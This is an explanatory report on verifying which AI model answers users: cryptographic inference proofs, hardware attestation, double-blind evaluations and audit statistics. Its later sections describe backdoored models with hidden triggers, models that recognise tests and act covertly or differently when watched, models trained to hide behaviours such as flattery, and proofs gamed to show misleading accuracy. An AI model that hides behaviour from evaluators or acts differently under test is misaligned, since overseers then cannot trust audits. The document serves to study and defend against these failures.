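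| Sable (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | No | 84.7 s | 6.27 s |

By this measure, FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM, but some of the improvement comes from better chips, and the systems don't prove exactly the same thing. The measure can also mislead, as in the last row. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, but the proof still has to cover the commitment to all 30.5 billion, so the proving time per parameter used looks high.

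The improvement is larger when the comparison uses the same model. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve processes 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds when it works in batches.

noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and published early benchmarks on a single H100. Its system accepts up to 16,000 tokens, but it also needs whole-number arithmetic for the matrix multiplications.

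The summary of the May 2026 verification meeting, *AViD Workshop 2026*, calls real-time proofs for the most advanced models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is more cautious. Its first choice is to evaluate the evidence on computers isolated from any network, and it lists zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" in case they mature.

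### The cost of proving 1% of requests

A provider doesn't have to prove every answer. Proving an answer costs 70 to 95 times as much as ordinary inference, so proving a random 1% of requests would add 70% to 95% to the inference bill.

A large service could get useful assurance for less, because 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching a provider that substitutes 1% of its answers, however many answers it sends. For a service with a million requests a day, 300 proofs a day would add 2% to 3% to the bill. A hospital that sends 1,000 requests a day and wants evidence about its own requests would need a month to collect 300 proofs if it got them for 1% of those requests.

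That calculation assumes that a provider can never produce a valid proof for a substituted answer. Under FlashProve's default setting it sometimes can, because two models often choose the same next token. If the cheaper model's token matched the advertised model's 70% of the time, the provider could produce valid proofs for 70% of the substituted answers, and the customer would need about 1,000 proofs instead of 300.

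As with recomputation, the provider must commit to all its answers before someone else picks the sample. The customer has to treat a missing proof as evidence of cheating, because a dishonest provider would blame a technical fault. This is fair only if honest failures are very rare. Song's target is at most about one in a million.

The figure of 70 to 95 is hard to apply to a real service because, as Song notes, it compares proving with the time a model takes to read a text in a single pass. Writing takes more chip time than reading, so a service that writes long answers uses more chip time even without proofs, and proofs add proportionally less.

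The proving overhead in Solberg's results depends heavily on the baseline. Proving a 4,096-token text took 50 times as long as running his own software, but about 90 times as long as running the standard 8-bit software. The model wrote only 16 of those tokens. If it had written 512, his software would have needed about 20 seconds instead of two, and the ratio would have dropped from 50 to about 5. That lower ratio would understate the overhead, because software that handles one request at a time leaves much of the chip idle. A buyer therefore needs to know how long the answers were and how busy the comparison system was before relying on any overhead figure.

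### Checking the verifier

A bug in the program that checks the proofs could make it accept false ones. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lean code makes up 95.2% of the project's files, according to 杨.

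FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. According to Pogorelec, the team proved in Lean that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the fast one is correct but not a mathematical guarantee, since the tests may have missed an unusual case. If a customer and a provider disagreed about a result, they could run the slow verifier to settle it.

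The program that produces the proofs has no such guarantee. A bug in it couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could stop an honest provider from producing a proof or reveal something about the weights. Song says the Lean work covers zero knowledge for single requests but not yet for batches, and the headline speed comes from batches of 24.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not describe exactly the same system. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't check whether those definitions match what the designers intended. For example, a definition of "the model's output" that left out the last layer could allow a valid proof of the wrong statement. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work in a similar project went into writing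 and reviewing such statements, and that a full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. FlashProve includes an interactive tool to help reviewers with this.

### What a valid proof does not show

A valid proof shows that a particular model produced an answer, but not that the answer is right or the model is safe. If a hospital's model recommends a dangerous dose, the proof is still valid. An unsafe model's calculations are just as easy to prove as a safe one's. Other kinds of proof can show how accurate a committed model is on a particular dataset or how a developer trained it.

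A proof for one request also does not show that the same model answered the others. A provider could use the advertised model for the requests it expects to prove and a cheaper one for the rest.

The commitment doesn't identify the model by itself either. Gong, Liu and Li described the Hollow-LLM attack in 2026. According to Song, they showed that a provider can commit to weights that look like those of a large model but need far less computation. If the model's weights are public, customers can avoid this problem as long as anyone can recompute the commitment, as with Solberg's. If the weights are secret, the company could publish its commitment before the audit and attach proofs to the answers it gives the auditor. The hospital could then check the answers it receives against the same commitment to confirm that they came from the weights the auditor tested.

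Even then, the hidden instructions that the company adds to the hospital's questions would be a problem, because the hospital needs the complete input to check a FlashProve proof, including those instructions and any hidden reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Song's design would commit to the instructions and keep them secret, but he has demonstrated complete replies only on small models. A proof about the model also doesn't cover separate software, such as a safety filter.

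Anthropic hopes regulators could use such proofs to confirm that a company's chips are serving approved models. But Song points out that a proof shows only that the provider has a correct record of the calculation, not which chip performed it. A company could produce valid proofs for all its approved work and still use other chips for something else.

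## Can hardware vouch for the model it is running?

Remote attestation, a chip's signed report of the software it has loaded, can show customers which model they are using. They have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but don't have to see the weights, rerun the model or wait for a cryptographic proof.

The software runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Chip makers designed enclaves for people who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that such a company could read its customers' data, or run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. Enclaves guard against data being read by encrypting everything in their memory with a temporary key that never leaves the chip. Attestation guards against the program being switched, which is closer to the hospital's worry that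 the company has switched models since the audit.

### How attestation works

Suppose the company runs its model in an enclave and the hospital wants to check it.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control to it. These hashes are called measurements.
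3. The hospital sends the enclave a random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the random number.
5. The hospital uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that a genuine chip signed the report. It then checks the random number and compares the measurements with the ones it expects.

The random number stops the company from reusing an old report. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, and the hospital uses this key to set up an encrypted connection. Without this key, the company could show a genuine report from one machine and answer the hospital's questions on another.

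The hospital can't learn what the software does from a hash alone, so the company can publish source code that always compiles to the same file. Anyone can then compile it and compare the hashes, and one honest person who finds a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. This check doesn't cover the chip's lowest-level software, which Intel and AMD keep secret. The hospital has to trust them for that part, but every customer gets the same version, so the company can't prepare a special one for the hospital.

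The company won't publish its weights, so the measured software has to hash them as it loads them and add the result to the report. The hospital can compare this hash with the one from the audit.

Attestation doesn't make the measured software safe. If that software lets an administrator log in from outside, the administrator can change it after the chip has signed the report. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in Kubernetes, a common system for managing groups of servers. Kubernetes administrators can enter a protected virtual machine with full control. The EnclaveX design gives the decryption keys only to the measured application and turns off the functions that copy the application's memory.

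### From the processor to the GPU

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which lie outside the processor's enclave. NVIDIA's H100 and later GPUs therefore have a protected mode with its own attestation. Software in the processor's enclave sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report. The software traces the report's certificates back to NVIDIA, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked, and compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The two chips encrypt the data passing between them.

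This encryption takes time. Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 GPU and found that protection increased the time between output tokens by 35% to 74%. The increase tended to be smaller when the server handled more requests at once, because the GPU then spent more of its time calculating. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "up to 98%" of unprotected performance. Large models on busy servers may reach that, but buyers should measure the slowdown on their own workloads.

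Attesting the processor and GPU together took about 1.2 seconds. The researchers ran the verifier on the same machine and had to skip some checks because their server was a pre-production model, so a remote customer might wait longer.

### Connecting an audit to each answer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to link an audit result to the model a customer uses. As an optional first step, the company compresses its model inside an enclave, which signs a record linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions.

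Next, the company and the auditor each check the attestation of a fresh enclave. The company sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and the code that scores the answers. Neither can see what the other sent. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

Finally, the company serves customers from another enclave. This enclave looks up the public audit record, hashes the model it has received and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the record. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. The hospital could therefore check every answer it receives.

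The design has six security goals:

- **Model verifiability:** the signed record identifies the weights and the code by their hashes.
- **Audit verifiability:** the record links the score to an approved version of the audit.
- **Confidentiality:** the weights and the test data stay secret.
- **Transparency:** anyone can see the hashes of the enclave software, the model and the audit, and can check how to build the software.
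- **Statelessness:** nothing from one customer's session remains for the next.
- **Output verifiability:** customers can check that an answer came from the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation. For comparison, they ran the same version without an enclave and a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU.

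| | Processor with enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Running without a GPU added much more to the cost. The paper reports a total overhead of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that figure is for the processor without the enclave. With the enclave, the overhead is about 48 times, based on the prices in the table. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with protected GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times, and later measurements on the H200 suggest it could be lower still.

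The enclave didn't cause the lower scores, since the 4-bit model did about as well without it. But the gap between the 4-bit and 16-bit models reveals a weakness in the optional first step. A company could have the compressed model audited and then serve the full one. The signed record would show that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so a careful verifier would ask for an audit of the version customers use.

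Attestation can also cover the hidden instructions that a company adds to its customers' questions, which were a problem for cryptographic proofs. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score funding applications. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. For each application, an enclave would sign a record containing hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text that the model received, and the model and scoring rules. An appeals body could then check that the agency had used the rules it declared, without publishing them. Like a cryptographic proof, a valid record doesn't show that the model made a good decision.

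### Attesting to training and evaluation

_PAL*M_ (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to most stages of a model's development and use, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning, compression, evaluation and deployment. For each operation, an enclave hashes the inputs and outputs, and the chip signs the result. For example, a training record links the finished weights to the dataset, the settings and the model's design, while an evaluation record links a score to a model and a test.

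Verifiers can link these records. If the model hash at the end of a fine-tuning record matches the hash that comes with the answer the hospital receives, the hospital knows which fine-tuning run produced the model that answered it.

Training datasets are often too large for the enclave's memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change them. The enclave therefore hashes each item as it reads it. But training usually reads the data in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. The researchers use a hash that ignores order:

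H = h(d<sub>1</sub>, 1) × h(d<sub>2</sub>, 2) × … × h(d<sub>n</sub>, n) mod q

Here d<sub>i</sub> is the i-th item, h turns an item and its position into a number, and q is a very large prime. If h gives 3, 5 and 7 for three items, their product is 105 in whatever order the enclave reads them. If the owner swaps two items on the disk, their positions no longer match and the product changes.

The researchers tested this on an Intel processor with an H100 GPU. The last column of the table is calculated from their running times. In the first four rows, the data stayed on disk.

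| Operation | Without attestation | With attestation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistics for a collection of books | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 on those books | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Answering one question with Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
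| Answering 50 questions with Llama 3.1 8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

Hashing an item takes about 2.5 milliseconds, which is long compared with computing simple statistics but short compared with training. When the data fitted into the enclave's memory, the increase was below 3% in each of the first four rows. For a single question, nearly all the extra time went on hashing, which took about as long as it did for 50 questions. Most of the hashing time was probably spent on the 15-gigabyte model, so a service that keeps the model loaded might need to hash it only once.

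The paper reports smaller percentages, such as 66% for a single question, because it divides the extra time by the total time. Both columns come from a machine that was already in protected mode, so neither includes the overhead of that mode.

How much a verifier can learn from these records depends on what she knows about the hashes. An auditor can't determine from the hash of a training dataset whether the dataset contained her test questions. To check this, someone would have to write a program that searches the dataset inside the enclave and attests to the result. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed their system so that developers can add new checks of this kind.

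### Pilots and early products

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used a protected H100, the small public model GPT-2 and, according to Trask and colleagues, five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed its central goal because neither side had a real secret to protect.

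In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a test in which both sides had real secrets. Google put its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model into an enclave on its own cloud. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, supplied questions that no model had ever processed. They came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

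Both sides had to approve the code before the enclave would run it. OpenMined's software lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. But Gemini's code depended on some of Google's private functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work. AVERI went ahead knowing that it couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list.

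The pilot relied on Google in two other ways. Google's services signed and verified the attestation reports, and outsiders couldn't build an exact copy of the enclave's operating system because the build process uses private signing keys. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave as secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. That is less reassuring when the cloud provider also owns the model under test. The pilot was still an advance, since Google normally receives an evaluator's questions in readable form, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests.

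It also covered only the evaluation. To show Gemini's customers that they are using the model AVERI tested, Google would need something like the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' design.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing cost. Standard procedures might reduce the legal and review work. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

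Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a system design that keeps customers' data and Claude's weights encrypted except while processing them. A small program called the loader decrypts them and passes them to the AI chips. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed. A separate server checks the loader's attestation before giving it the decryption keys, so the rest of the system can change often without gaining access to the secrets. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* also outlines how to protect the AI chips, either with their built-in security features or by linking them to the processor's enclave.

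If Anthropic runs the server that holds the keys, its customers have to trust what it says about what the server approves. The company is exploring ways for others to check the code and run their own key servers, but it describes the work as early research and doesn't commit to a product. According to Bicakci, Microsoft has gone further with an Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes the approved versions of the model, the software and the hidden instructions.

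### What the verifier has to trust

The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could build in a secret weakness or certify a fake chip. Rival states may not trust chips made in each other's countries. Even if the manufacturer is honest, the key it uses to certify chips could leak, and whoever had it could sign false reports that looked genuine.

One response is to run the same audit on chips from several manufacturers and accept the result only if they agree. Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes the result more reliable but the secrets less safe. With three manufacturers, a false result would require all three protections to be broken, but breaking any one of them could leak the weights or the test questions. If each protection has an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that all three are broken is about 0.01%, and the chance that at least one is broken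 is about 14%.

The measured software can also have bugs. The attestation report identifies which version is running, so the verifier can refuse versions with known flaws.

Physical custody is a harder problem, because researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated current protections. A cloud customer may accept this risk, since the cloud company guards its buildings and has little reason to break into its own machines. A verifier can't assume this when the company making the claim also owns the machines. Anthropic's design relies on its cloud providers for physical security, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis.

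*AViD Workshop 2026* describes several possible defences. Sealed enclosures could keep intruders out, or at least record that someone had got in. Other devices could monitor the hardware's physical properties for signs of tampering. Open-source chip designs would let outsiders look for weaknesses, though someone would still have to check that the factory had followed the design. Layering these defences would make secret tampering more expensive. According to the workshop's summary, attestation is unlikely to be enough by itself against a hostile state that controls the whole data centre.

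### Models too large for one enclave

The weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, and according to the workshop's May 2026 summary, current protected hardware is generally unsuitable for running or training these models at scale. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that a model fits in the memory of one GPU, and the GPU in their tests had 94 gigabytes. A three-terabyte model would need at least 32 such GPUs for the weights alone, all attested and connected by encrypted links.

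Newer hardware may remove this limit for inference. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects 72 GPUs and 36 processors as a single unit. Even if each GPU held only 94 gigabytes, the system would have room for nearly seven terabytes. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's protection, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. But nobody has yet published a double-blind evaluation on this scale, and Trask and colleagues name larger protected clusters as their next milestone. Training runs that use many such systems would be even harder.

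### Attestation or proof?

| | Hardware attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 35% to 74% more time per token in Schambach and colleagues' test; as little as 2% according to NVIDIA | About 70 to 95 times the cost of ordinary inference for FlashProve |
| What the verifier must trust | The chip maker, its keys, the measured software and whoever guards the machines | Standard cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proof |
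| What it can cover | All the software in the enclave, including filters and hidden instructions | One precisely defined calculation |
| Readiness in late 2026 | On sale, but few AI services offer it to their customers | Prototypes |

Attestation is more practical for a hospital that wants evidence with every answer, because it is much cheaper and can cover more of the product. A proof is better when the verifier can't trust the chip or the people around it, because breaking into the machine doesn't help anyone prove a false statement. But proofs have trouble with large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that memory limits what a machine can prove.

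A company could attest to every answer and also produce proofs for a small random sample. Someone who had broken the chip's protection could forge the attestations but not the proofs.

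## Does a passed audit show how the model will behave afterwards?

A passed audit shows how a model did on the auditor's questions. It is good evidence about other questions only if the company stopped changing the model before it could find out what the auditor would ask. Even then, the audit reveals little about rare failures.

Hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof could show the hospital that it is using the model the auditor tested. But even if that model got 99% of the test questions right, calling it accurate is a prediction about questions nobody has asked yet.

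### Valid proofs of misleading scores

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover a whole test as well as a single answer. A company can prove that its committed model answered a certain share of the test questions correctly. It can similarly prove fairness, for example by showing that the model approves nearly equal shares of men and women in a test dataset.

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a dishonest company could obtain a valid proof of over 99% accuracy on the audit data for a model that was right less than 30% of the time on fresh samples from the same source. One of their examples is an insurer that saves money by denying claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. Fairness proofs had the same weakness. On three datasets, the gap between two groups' approval rates was close to zero in the audit and close to 100 percentage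 points afterwards.

The cryptography worked in every case, because each proof was a true statement about one fixed set of questions. The problem was that the company knew some or all of the test data before it had to commit to a model. Adding a proof that the company had run its training program correctly did not help, and neither did standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data.

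Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes for proving accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found six at least partly vulnerable, including three that were clearly so. The descriptions of the other three were unclear about when the company would see the test data, but they suggested using public datasets, which any company could study in advance. The experiments mostly used decision trees, which are simple models that sort cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. Early results suggest that neural networks have the same weakness, but the researchers have not shown how large the gap could be for a modern language model.

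### Commit first, then draw the questions

The repair is to do things in a different order:

1. The company finishes its model and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The auditor draws fresh test data at random.
3. The company runs the committed model on the data and proves the result.
4. The auditor retires the data and never uses it to test that company again.

The model can't depend on questions the auditor had not yet drawn, so its score is an unbiased estimate of how it would do on other questions from the same source, however the company trained it. Luck and colleagues prove that this order gives the guarantee an auditor wants, with a small margin of error, and that existing proof systems can provide the third step.

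The fourth step is necessary because the company usually has to see the questions to run the model on them. It could then use them to prepare its next model, so an auditor who reuses a test set can't rule out that the new model was prepared for it. Collecting new data for every audit is expensive. The auditor could hide the questions from the company during the test, using an enclave or more elaborate cryptography, or could test the model continuously on real customers' requests.

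The repair does not work for some properties, such as differential privacy, which guarantees that no single person's record has much influence on a trained model. Companies usually achieve it by adding random noise during training, so an auditor can't check it by drawing fresh questions. Luck and colleagues found that a company could prove it had followed the right procedure and still give some people much less privacy than it claimed. Having each person sign their own record might fix this, but the researchers leave an efficient version to future work.

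### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a model's true error rate is e, and the auditor measures a rate of ê on n independent questions. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by δ or more:

P(|ê − e| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e<sup>−2nδ²</sup>

(The e on the right is the mathematical constant 2.718.) To be within 2 percentage points with 99% confidence, the auditor sets δ to 0.02 and the right-hand side to 0.01. This gives

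n = ln(200) / (2 × 0.02²) = 5.298 / 0.0008 ≈ 6,623

The required sample size does not depend on how many customers the model has or how it works inside. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the sample to about 26,500. Because the inequality covers every possible error rate, it gives a larger sample than some cases need. If the auditor already knew the error rate was about 5%, roughly 800 questions would be enough for the original 2-point margin.

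An auditor who has to pass or fail the model also needs a pass mark. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 5%. The auditor asks 10,000 questions and passes any model that gets at most 7% of them wrong. A model with a true error rate of 5% then has less than a 0.1% chance of failing, and a model with a true error rate above 9% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. With 40,000 questions, the auditor can lower the pass mark to 6% and rule out error rates above 7% with the same confidence.

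Auditing fairness requires larger samples because the auditor has to estimate a rate for each group. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample needs about 132,000 applicants to include 6,623 from that group. Sampling the group separately requires fewer applicants.

The questions also must be independent. Suppose the auditor writes ten versions of each of 660 questions, and the model's results on versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 6,600 results then contain about as much information as 1,200 independent ones.

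Even a large, independent sample describes only the source it came from. Suppose a medical model gets 2% of questions about adults wrong and 30% of questions about children. If 5% of the audit questions concern children, the model's overall error rate is 3.4%, and the auditor may reasonably pass it. A children's hospital that relied on the result would get wrong answers at nearly nine times the rate measured in the audit.

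### Failures too rare to see

When a failure is very harmful, the auditor hopes to see none. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, by the same calculation as for false log entries.

A service that answers a million similar requests a day could therefore still fail on nearly 1,000 of them. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

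Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to get more information from a small test. A model that refuses a harmful request today might comply if someone asked again, because its answers are partly random. For each request, the researchers estimate the probability of a harmful answer, even if it is tiny. They then look at how the highest probability grows as they include more requests. They found that it approximately follows

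−log<sub>10</sub> p = c × n<sup>−k</sup>

where n is the number of requests, p is the highest probability among them, and c and k are numbers estimated from the test. If c is 32 and k is 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 10 |

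An auditor who asked this model 1,000 questions, once each, would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The trend across those questions would still indicate problems at 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the single riskiest request, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The forecasts depend heavily on the ten highest probabilities in the test, so an unlucky sample can mislead. The researchers also assumed that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones.

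### Hidden triggers

Forecasting works when the model's risky behaviour increases gradually from one request to the next. A backdoor may cause no such increase, because it is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be known only to the person who planted the backdoor, and an auditor usually doesn't know it. In experiments with GPT-2, *Trust from afar* found that a model with a backdoor passed every ordinary set of questions, while one question designed with the trigger in mind exposed the backdoor.

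Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train its loan model. The firm could plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, and the model would be as accurate on ordinary applications as an honestly trained one.

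"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first proves a theorem about testers who can query a model but can't see its weights. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model that sorts inputs into categories, and finding even one input on which the altered version differs from the original would take such a tester an astronomically long time. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most online security.

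The second theorem is stronger but covers fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple training methods, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve efficiently. One assumption concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other concerns finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network. Neither proof covers the way companies train large language models, so inspecting such a model's weights might still reveal a backdoor.

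Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that a defender can reconstruct a common kind of backdoor, in which the attacker plants the trigger rule only through the labels on some training examples. If those examples are enough to teach the rule to the attacked model, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it with the same training method. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor of this kind was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

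This is more useful after an incident than during an audit. The defender needs the weights and examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and an auditor who has never seen the backdoor triggered doesn't have those examples. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover a developer who interferes with training in other ways, as in the theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

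An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

One example is a program that adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong results for 15% of inputs. Suppose you want 27 + 45 and fear that someone has tampered with that particular sum. You pick a random number, such as 60, and ask the program for 27 + 60, which is 87, and for 45 − 60, which is −15, or 85 after adding 100. You then ask for 87 + 85 and get 72, the right result, without asking for 27 + 45. If errors are independent, all three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

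This works because addition has a structure that lets you calculate one result from several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar guarantees for models whose correct outputs nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain other simple rules. Requests for medical advice have no obvious structure of this kind, so nobody can yet apply these guarantees to a chatbot.

Another option is to check each answer as it arrives. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove each answer to a simple checking program. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6. It divides both, and any number that divides both must also divide their difference, 18 − 12 = 6, so no common divisor can be larger. The best version was right 98.6% of the time and proved its answer 96.7% of the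 time.

This guarantee applies to each answer, unlike an audit score. The checking program rejects any wrong answer with high probability, even one from a model with a backdoor. But the guarantee is available only where someone can write a program to check whether an answer is right, and nobody has a program that can check whether an answer to a patient is safe and honest.

### Models that recognise tests

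Models can often recognise that they are in a test, and some behave differently when they do. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use. The leading commercial models performed well above chance. Given one record of each kind, each of the four open-source models would pick out the evaluation about 80% of the time.

Developers also see signs in their own tests that models recognize when they are being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The true rate of recognition may be higher. Anthropic acknowledged in a June 2026 system card (its term for a model card) that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always put such awareness into words.

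It is less clear how much this recognition affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often a model acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. Recognition doesn't always make a model look better, either. Hsu and Arnesen found that six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real situations.

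This uncertainty can stop an audit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The uncertainty can also make a safety improvement hard to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that when OpenAI trained models not to pursue hidden goals (scheming), they acted covertly less often but became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests.

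Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a model can react to signs of testing, a finite set of tests can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when those signs are present. He trained a small Llama model to follow a rule reliably when the prompt openly mentioned an evaluation, and it followed the rule less reliably when the prompt only implied one.

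The theorem is almost true by definition, since two models that behave identically in every test will get identical results. It doesn't establish how likely a real model is to behave differently outside the tests. Testing is still useful because it can reveal failures and measure how often they occur under the conditions tested. An auditor can also make tests harder for a model to recognise by using requests that resemble real ones. But using new questions doesn't remove the problem, because a model may still recognise a test by its style.

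### What inspecting the model's internals adds

If a model's behaviour can mislead, an auditor might look at its weights and activations instead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An auditor with access only to the model's answers couldn't do this.

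Such tools have been less successful at finding unknown problems. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

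With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best method, which had another AI model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0% without access to the weights. Tools that read or changed the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without these tools. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the agent didn't use it or couldn't separate it from the noise.

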